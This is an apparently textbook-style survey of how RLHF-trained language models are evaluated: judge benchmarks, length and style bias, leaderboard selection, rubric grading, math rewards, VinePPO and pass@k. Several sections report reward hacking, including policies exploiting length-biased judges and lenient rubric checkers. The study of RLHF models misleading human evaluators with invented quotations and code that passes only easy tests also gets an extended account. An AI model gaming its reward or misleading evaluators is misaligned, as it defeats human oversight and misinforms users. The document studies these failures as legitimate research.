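Harder prompts separate models better if the judge can grade the responses accurately. Li and colleagues found that win rates between pairs of models moved further from 50% as the prompts met more of their seven criteria. They also compared 250 prompts chosen by their method with 250 random ones from another collection of user requests. Model rankings on the chosen prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. A random sample of user requests is more representative of what people ask, but many of those requests are so easy or vague that the responses hardly differ in quality.

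Human judgements also become less informative as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on responses from the initial model, 70% on responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on responses from RLHF-trained policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so researchers need more comparisons late in training to detect a gain of the same size.

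MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also don't test long conversations, since MT-Bench has only two turns and the other two have one. Model judges may also be less reliable in longer conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey that now includes work from 2026, describes evidence that a judge's reliability can drift over successive rounds of adversarial conversation.

### Current use and saturation

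Recent papers often use several of these benchmarks together. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) test on AlpacaEval 2.0, both versions of Arena-Hard, WildBench and a creative writing benchmark, but not MT-Bench. They call the benchmarks they use standard. GPT-4o is the judge for all of them, a choice for which they cite two papers from 2025. Because GPT-4o was not AlpacaEval's original judge, their AlpacaEval win rates are not comparable with those on its 2024 leaderboard.

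The researchers train with GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no value function and compares each response with others to the same prompt. The reward comes from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, so the judge is at least a different model. Their method, GOLF, also shows the policy written criticism of its failed responses. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-8B on the two versions of Arena-Hard.

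| Training | Arena-Hard, first version | Arena-Hard, second version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 33.9% |
| Reward from a direct grade | 82.8% | 41.7% |
| Reward from pairwise comparison | 81.2% | 50.1% |
| Reward from a grading rubric | 81.9% | 50.1% |
| Pairwise reward with criticism | 82.0% | 49.6% |
| GOLF | 80.9% | 52.0% |

On the first version, all the trained policies score within two points of each other, which is about the standard error of one score, so someone using only that version would have concluded that all these methods work equally well. On the second version, the scores are spread over ten points. The direct grade is best on the first version and worst on the second, and GOLF is the opposite.

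A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain this. Policies trained from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, had plenty of room to improve on the first version, yet their scores ranged only from 49% to 52%, compared with 12% to 25% on the second. The first version may be less sensitive to the differences between these methods. Huang, Cheng and colleagues report each method's best performance during training, so if they chose the best checkpoint using the benchmarks, all the scores are somewhat too high.

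MT-Bench was nearly saturated from the start. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on it in 2023, and by 2024 the benchmark could no longer separate most strong models. AlpacaEval is nearing saturation even for small models. Qwen-3-8B beat the GPT-4 Turbo responses 55% of the time before this training and 65% to 72% after it. The comparison responses in AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard are from 2023 models, so the leading models of 2026 would very likely win almost every comparison. Both benchmarks can still show whether training improves a small model, but the second Arena-Hard is better for comparing methods at this size.

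New comparison responses would restore some of the lost range, but the judge also has to be capable enough to assess the policy's responses. Dubois, Li and colleagues assumed a judge much stronger than the policy, which was reasonable when GPT-4 judged a seven-billion-parameter model, but they pointed out that nobody building a state-of-the-art model has such a judge. GPT-4o is probably still adequate for judging an eight-billion-parameter policy on everyday requests. It would often be judging work it could not have produced if the policy were a 2026 frontier model responding to difficult requests.

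## Length, style and persuasion in judged comparisons

A policy can win more comparisons without giving better answers if the judge favours something easy to produce, such as length. The bias often starts in the preference data, where the longer response is slightly more likely to be preferred. The reward model readily learns this bias because length is much easier to learn than accuracy, and PPO then lengthens responses while the reward keeps rising. If the final judge has the same bias, the win rate rises too, even on new prompts.

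### How training amplifies a preference for length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed this process from the preference data to the finished policy. They trained LLaMA-7B models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, which people compared. Stack has answers to technical questions, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both responses, one of them after being prompted to be unhelpful.

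| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
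| Win rate against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The amplification of length bias is clearest on WebGPT. The longer answer is preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores follow length closely, and PPO more than doubles the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most pairs throughout training. In most of the pairs where they had high confidence, the longer response was preferred. Nearly all their high-confidence mistakes came from scoring the longer response higher when the shorter one was preferred.

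To separate length from other gains, the researchers sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. This estimate is shaky because few SFT answers were as long as the PPO answers. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length still explained all but 15% of the gain. The gain on Stack depends less on length, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

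Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded only length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length. For WebGPT they set L to 156 tokens, so a 100-token answer earns 0.64, a 156-token answer earns 1, and a 212-token answer earns 0.64 again. The resulting policies did about as well against the SFT model as those trained with learned rewards. The judges were AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators on 500 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about two points and the differences between the two rewards could easily be chance.

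Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. When the researchers sampled eight SFT responses and picked the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these responses were longer than those of the length-only policies. Removing the KL penalty also made the length-only policies' responses longer on these two datasets but lowered their win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to add length through more descriptive text. Length-only training may therefore have improved the responses a little. The result is a stronger criticism of the learned reward models than of the judges, because training with those models raised the win rate no more than training toward a target length did.

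Much of the extra length was also unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. On Stack, the researchers removed preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. This lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 70% to 62%, but the policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy. On RLCD, the same balancing barely reduced the reward model's length bias, and the policy did worse. None of the remedies worked on all three datasets.

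### The length-controlled win rate

Even if the reward has no length bias, the judge may have one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed how easily this distorts AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal responses rose from 50% to 64% when they asked it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when they asked it to be concise.

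Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt. With the comparison model fixed, it can be written as

P(judge prefers the policy's response) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ )

- θ is the model term, which describes how well the policy does against the comparison model in general.
- Δ is the length of the policy's response minus the length of the comparison response, and s is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further addition counts for less. The coefficient φ describes how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this policy.
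- γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the comparison model, and ψ describes how much the policy's chances depend on it.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues first estimate γ for every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, compute σ(θ + ψγ) for each prompt and average the results.

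Suppose a policy has θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8, and s is 500 characters. If the policy's responses to three prompts are each 500 characters longer than the comparison responses, the length term for each is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61.

| Prompt term ψγ | Predicted win probability | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 48% | 33% |
| 0 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 57% |
| Average | 60% | 45% |

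The policy appears to beat the comparison model, but length accounts for its lead in the regression. Tripling the extra length to 1,500 characters would raise the length term only to 0.80, because tanh has nearly levelled off.

Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement that is likely but not certain to be real (p = 0.07). With this control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 42% to 52% when the researchers varied how much detail they told it to give. The adjustment also reordered the leaderboard. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while that of a Mistral model whose responses were more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models trained on preferences lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that their training had exploited the judge's bias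 toward longer responses.

A developer could also game the adjusted score by cutting a model's responses to a few characters wherever they would lose anyway. The regression would then attribute the losses to the responses' short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They now penalise large values of φ, which reduces the gamed score to 12.2% but doesn't eliminate the problem.

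### Useful length and other features of style

Longer answers are often better, so the regression, like the length adjustment for summaries, may remove credit that a policy has earned by, for example, adding a warning or a missing step. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare responses as if they were equally long.

The main reply is that length-adjusted scores match human votes better than unadjusted ones, even though voters were free to reward length. If most of the extra length had been useful, removing its effect should have made the match worse. But this holds only on average across many models. A particular training run may well have produced longer answers that people prefer, so it makes sense to report both the adjusted and unadjusted win rates and read some of the responses when the two differ.

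The adjusted gain in win rate can be smaller or larger than the raw gain. Huang, Cheng and colleagues compared several rewards for chat training in 2026 and reported both rates for policies trained with a grading rubric. Raw win rate rose by almost the same amount for Llama-3.1-8B (10.3 points) and Qwen-3-8B (10.2 points), but the adjusted rate rose by only 4.3 points for Llama and by 16.3 for Qwen. Someone reading only the raw figures would conclude that the training had worked about equally well on both models.

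The regression can adjust for other features in the same way, with a term for each. Chatbot Arena later introduced a similar adjustment called "style control", which adds response length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression behind its ratings. The adjusted ratings estimate how models would rank if their responses were formatted alike. As with length, some formatting is useful, such as a numbered list in a recipe.

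Style control can only adjust for features someone has thought to count, so it would not detect a policy that had learned to sound more certain or to invent a convincing statistic.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human judges can be misled in this way. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

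The question-answering task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

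Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the programming problems, both with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate 250 questions per dataset, without telling them which model had written each response.

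| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong responses approved, before and after RLHF | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in the model's ability don't affect it. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than random guessing.

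The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they did not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead in a control run, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem and that their PPO implementation worked.

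Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. One response supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In programming, one wrong solution from the RLHF-trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's solution to the same problem passed 58% of them, but its error was easy to find because the code was clearly organised.

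"Mislead" describes the effect on evaluators and does not require the model to intend it. A policy that learns to write coherent arguments will be more convincing whether it is right or wrong. The programming result is also partly a consequence of the reward, which was designed to imitate evaluators' habit of checking only easy cases. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss because researchers commonly use such votes to train reward models. All of these results come from small models on two tasks, and evaluators judged one response at a time. They might have caught some of the errors if they had seen two responses side by side.

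Human win rate is a weaker final standard than it looks, because evaluators provide an independent check on a reward model only if they can notice errors missed by the annotators whose judgments trained it. If both groups have the same few minutes and the same habits, they will tend to approve the same mistakes. The risk is small for a short summary that a reader can compare with the original post, and much larger for a long argument or a program. Collecting more votes would only measure the evaluators' mistaken preference more precisely. Giving some evaluators extra time, expert help or a reference solution on a sample of prompts would be more useful, because it would show whether they still prefer the policy's outputs.

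### Judges that favour related models

A model judge may favour its own responses, or those of a model from the same family, because they resemble what it would have written. This bias is hard to separate from differences in how lenient judges are. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compared judges, Mistral Large had its highest win rate when judging itself, but it also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a win rate nearly ten points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral Large still preferred both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to itself. The researchers conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the real differences between models.

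More recent evidence is ambiguous in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had several models check whether responses from Qwen2.5-7B met specific criteria, and compared the results with the majority verdict of three leading models from different companies. A larger Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37% of criteria on medical prompts, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini and 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. It may have favoured responses from its own model family, or it may be lenient in general. Having it check another family's responses as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

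The bias matters most when a policy learns from one model's judgements and a related model evaluates it. Comparing two checkpoints of the same policy is safer because both are equally related to the judge, but training could still move the later checkpoint closer to the judge's style. The best precaution is to use judges from several model families and check that they agree on the direction of a change. This does not remove biases that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer responses.

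### Selection on public leaderboards

A public leaderboard with human voters avoids self-preference, but a developer can still test many versions of a model, release the one that scores best and never publish the other scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that some companies had tested many unreleased models there. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

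Submitting several versions of a model and reporting only the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. That 17-point gap is ordinary noise, since the margins of error were about 20 points. But if a developer submitted 27 identical models with margins of that size, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average, equivalent to a 53% win rate against an equal model.

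Singh and colleagues report much larger effects from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in a published reply that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes come in. Arena has an interest in defending its leaderboard, and several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to it.

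Arena is right that fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from noise, but they leave the part that comes from real differences in style. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and they scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the difference is real, the higher-scoring version will keep its lead in new votes. According to The Decoder, the leaderboard's operators think it is good if testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable as long as those preferences reflect quality. Testing 27 versions is also best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with votes as the reward, so it can select for voters' mistakes.

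Training on Arena data has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising this share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about its own leaderboard. But the result is directly relevant to the many researchers who use Arena-Hard to evaluate RLHF, because a large gain may only mean that the training data resembled the test.

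Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena lets every developer test several versions of a model before release (LMArena, 2025). It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. This addresses noise in the score, but readers still cannot see how many versions a developer tried.

### Grading with rubrics

Many of these problems arise because a judge has to reduce everything about a response to one preference. A rubric instead lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain, and a model checks each criterion separately. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rubrics as a middle ground between fixed checks and a single overall score. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

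reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

If a medical answer is graded on three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 and meets only the first two, it scores 0.8. The researcher can see which criterion it missed, but couldn't learn this from an ordinary reward model's score.

A policy can still exploit the model that checks the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. At regular intervals, they had three leading models recheck the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

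Both checkers often accepted a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its training reward was still rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

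A stronger checker does not help if the rubric is incomplete. Even with one, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the rubric weights were positive, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward mentioning something, so a policy could score higher by adding claims and lose little if some were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria correlated with longer answers containing more claims, though this does not establish cause. Rubrics can therefore bring back the length bias they might be expected to remove.

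Several papers from 2026 try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation. It randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template raises the score less reliably. This cannot supply a criterion that was missing from the start. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between the policy's responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown, so it simulates ways of exploiting a rubric before training and repairs the gaps it finds. Whichever method researchers use, a higher rubric score is convincing only if judges who have not seen the rubric also prefer the new responses.

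## Mathematics problems with checkable answers

A program can grade mathematics problems that have a known final answer. It compares the policy's answer with an answer key and returns 1 or 0, which PPO can use directly as the reward. Chat responses are instead judged by people or models, whose mistakes training can exploit. Training on a "verifiable reward" like the one for mathematics is not strictly RLHF, because it involves no human preferences. But the optimiser and the KL penalty are the same, so researchers who develop RLHF methods often test them on mathematics too. For instance, in *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a faster way of running RLHF on Reddit summaries, a general chatbot and grade-school mathematics.

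Learning progress is easier to interpret on these problems because the average training reward is accuracy on the training problems and the test metric is accuracy on new ones. If training accuracy rises and test accuracy does not, the policy has probably overfitted. On a summarisation task, a rising reward with no gain in measured quality could also come from a faulty reward model or a biased judge. If neither accuracy rises, either the optimiser is failing or the problems are too hard for the policy to earn any reward.

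Learned rewards are also prone to overoptimisation in mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a "verifier" to predict whether a solution is correct and used it to pick the highest-rated of many sampled solutions. Accuracy improved up to 400 samples per problem and then declined, which they attribute to solutions that fool the verifier. Gao and colleagues later measured the same effect with best-of-n sampling. A fixed check has no learned errors to exploit.

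The reward and the metric can still diverge if researchers reward more than a correct answer. *Agent-R1* (2025) compares four optimisers on GSM8K, the grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues introduced, with a reward that covers both the answer and its format. Reinforce++ reached fairly high accuracy but a much lower reward than the other three, so a researcher who compared only the rewards would have underrated it.

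### From a problem to a reward

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, prints one of the GSM8K training problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells in total. In training, the problem goes through these steps:

1. The text of the problem becomes the prompt, usually with an instruction on how to mark the final answer.
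2. The policy samples a solution. It might write that Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May and 48 + 24 = 72 altogether, and finish with "The answer is 72".
3. A program finds the marked answer, 72, and ignores everything before it.
4. The program compares this answer with the key. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' set-up, the reward is 1 if the two strings match exactly and 0 otherwise.

A solution that stops at 24 earns nothing. Neither does one that ends with "seventy-two", although it is correct.

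The policy usually writes several solutions to each problem. GRPO, the PPO variant without a value function, compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If three of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.375, each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem in that round. The training problems therefore have to suit the policy's current ability.

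The written reasoning earns no reward of its own, but the policy's accuracy depends on it. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

Most experiments use one or more of three sources of problems.

| | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems | 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems | 15 problems per paper, two papers a year |
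| Level | Grade school, two to eight steps | High-school competitions, five levels of difficulty | Invitational high-school competition |
| Answer | A number | A number or expression | A whole number from 0 to 999 |

Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write the GSM8K problems and had other workers solve them to catch mistakes. They estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so differences between scores above about 98% mean little. The problems require only basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Earlier datasets often reused one template with different names and numbers. Cobbe and colleagues avoided this so that a model could not do well on the test problems just by recognising a template.

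The MATH dataset is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes 12,500 problems in seven subjects, including algebra, geometry and probability. According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), the problems come from past competitions, including AIME. Cobbe and colleagues thought MATH was too difficult to measure progress accurately with 2021 models.

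Checking the answers to MATH problems also takes more care. A model can write the same fraction as 2/3 or in the typesetting language LaTeX, so the checking program first converts answers to a standard form.

Many researchers use only MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH test problems introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. The smaller set makes it practical to sample many solutions to each problem.

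*Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) classes the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as a medium-difficulty competition, on a scale from middle school to the Olympiads. AIME's whole-number answers are easy to check, and the problems are new each year. But each year's two exams contain only 30 problems in total, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in score are mostly noise.

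As with TL;DR, developers can check a new PPO implementation against published results on GSM8K. *Algorithm Baselines*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, reports that the accuracy of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model rose from 23.9% to 52.1% after supervised fine-tuning and to 64.0% after PPO. A half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 36.4% to 56.7% with PPO alone. These figures are less reliable as measures of mathematical skill, because a model may gain by learning the answer format, may have seen test problems in pretraining, or may improve even with arbitrary rewards.

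### How PPO assigns credit to reasoning steps

The policy gets a single reward for a whole solution, although some steps helped and others may have nearly ruined it. Working out how much each step contributed is "credit assignment", and PPO relies on its value function for this. With a reward of 1 or 0, and leaving out the KL penalty, the value V of an unfinished solution is the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. The advantage of a step is the change in this probability:

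A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Suppose the policy solves Natalia's problem 60% of the time from the start, and 95% of the time once it has correctly calculated the May sales. That step has an advantage of 0.35. A mistake that lowers the success rate from 60% to 5% has an advantage of −0.55.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) tests how well PPO's value network predicts these probabilities. It runs the policy 256 times from each intermediate step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. This estimates the true value with a standard error of about three percentage points. The paper reports the comparison for DeepSeekMath 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the MATH dataset.

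The value network often gave high values to partial solutions that were almost certain to fail, and low values to promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only about 65% by the end of training. Kazemnejad and colleagues also had the policy write five possible next steps from the same point, and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, its accuracy was little better than the 20% expected by chance.

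Its errors also grew at later steps of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the network can rely on memory for the first steps, which resemble its training data, but fails to generalise to later steps, which are more varied. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that each problem is practically a separate environment and that the network is trained on only a few solutions to each, perhaps eight.

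The usual diagnostic, explained variance, did not reveal any of this. It measures how much of the variation in outcomes the network predicts, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained value function. A network can probably reach such values by identifying which problems are easy, even if it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same solution.

VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling: the policy writes nine continuations from each step, and the share that reach the correct answer becomes the estimated value. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. With nine continuations, the estimate is always a multiple of one ninth, so it can never be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The high accuracy therefore suggests that most unfinished solutions are already close to certain success or certain failure, where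 sampling is very accurate.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then compared training methods. They tuned PPO extensively and gave VinePPO the same settings, so any difference between the two should come from the value estimates. Every method started from the same SFT model and trained on 64 solutions per problem. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

| Model and task | SFT | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
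|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

VinePPO did best in all four cases. Its lead over PPO was larger on MATH, where better credit assignment can help more. Taken alone, its 1.2-point lead on GSM8K with the larger model could be due to chance.

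The smaller model's score on MATH also depended on the number of continuations per step, rising from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Even one continuation, which can only give a value of 0 or 1, led to a slightly better policy than the value network did.

This sampling made training steps up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to two times slower for the larger. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy, and matched it in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. It also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, a comparison researchers can make only because training and testing use the same measure.

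*Segment Policy Optimization* builds on this work by estimating values for longer stretches of a solution instead of every step. It uses tokens the policy was unsure about to place the boundaries, because the solution could have gone differently there. The paper reports GSM8K accuracy 6 to 12 points higher than with PPO and GRPO, which is further evidence that better credit assignment helps.

PPO still beat GRPO in all four of Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparisons, though only barely on MATH with the smaller model, so using a poor value network worked better than using none. In *Agent-R1*'s GSM8K runs, where the model could use tools, GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, finished with the highest accuracy, and PPO was more volatile. The ranking of these methods seems to depend on the set-up and how carefully researchers tune each one.

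The 256-continuation test needs only a reward, so researchers could repeat it on summaries or chat with a reward model. It is unclear whether PPO's value network would do as badly on those tasks. A 48-token summary has few distinct steps, so poor credit assignment may matter less.

### Measuring pass@k

Pass@k, which needs only one of k answers to be correct, shows how many problems the policy can still solve occasionally. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

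pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. Researchers average the result over all problems. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, credit the formula to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

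Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 of 16 samples. After reinforcement learning, it always solves one of them and never solves the other. For the base model, pass@8 on each problem is

1 − C(14, 8) / C(16, 8) = 1 − 3,003 / 12,870 = 0.77

The trained model has a pass@k of 1 on one problem and 0 on the other, so its average is 0.5 for every k.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
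| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The trained model is four times as likely as the base model to be right when each gets one attempt, but the base model does better when each gets five or more.

The estimates for a single problem are rough. If the base model has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its true pass@8 is 0.66, but the formula gives 0.77 if 2 of the 16 samples are correct, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if none is. The estimator is unbiased, so these errors average out over many problems or repeated samples.

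### Whether training adds ability or concentrates it

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found the same crossover in real models, testing several model families and training algorithms on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@k than their base models when k was small, but lower pass@k when k was large. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did introduce new ways of reasoning.

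Supervised training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model for 100 passes through GSM8K, its single-attempt accuracy kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attribute the fall to overconfidence from seeing the same data repeatedly.

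One objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that pass@k overstates a base model's ability when k is large, because the check accepts lucky guesses. Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing has a 23% chance of solving a given problem in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Language models guess better than that, since they can often rule out most of the possible answers. Some of the base models' advantage may therefore come from varied guesses rather than reasoning.

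Problems can also be too easy to show learning progress. According to *Dataset: MATH500*, an informal web page, DeepSeekMath 7B models reach a correct answer to more than 99% of the MATH-500 problems if they get enough attempts. Reinforcement learning cannot noticeably raise a figure that high, so counting the problems a model answers correctly within many attempts at MATH-500 is nearly useless for detecting new ability.

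Other researchers replied that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer on a more varied set of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model. They reported higher pass@k than the base model's, including on some problems that the base model failed in every attempt.

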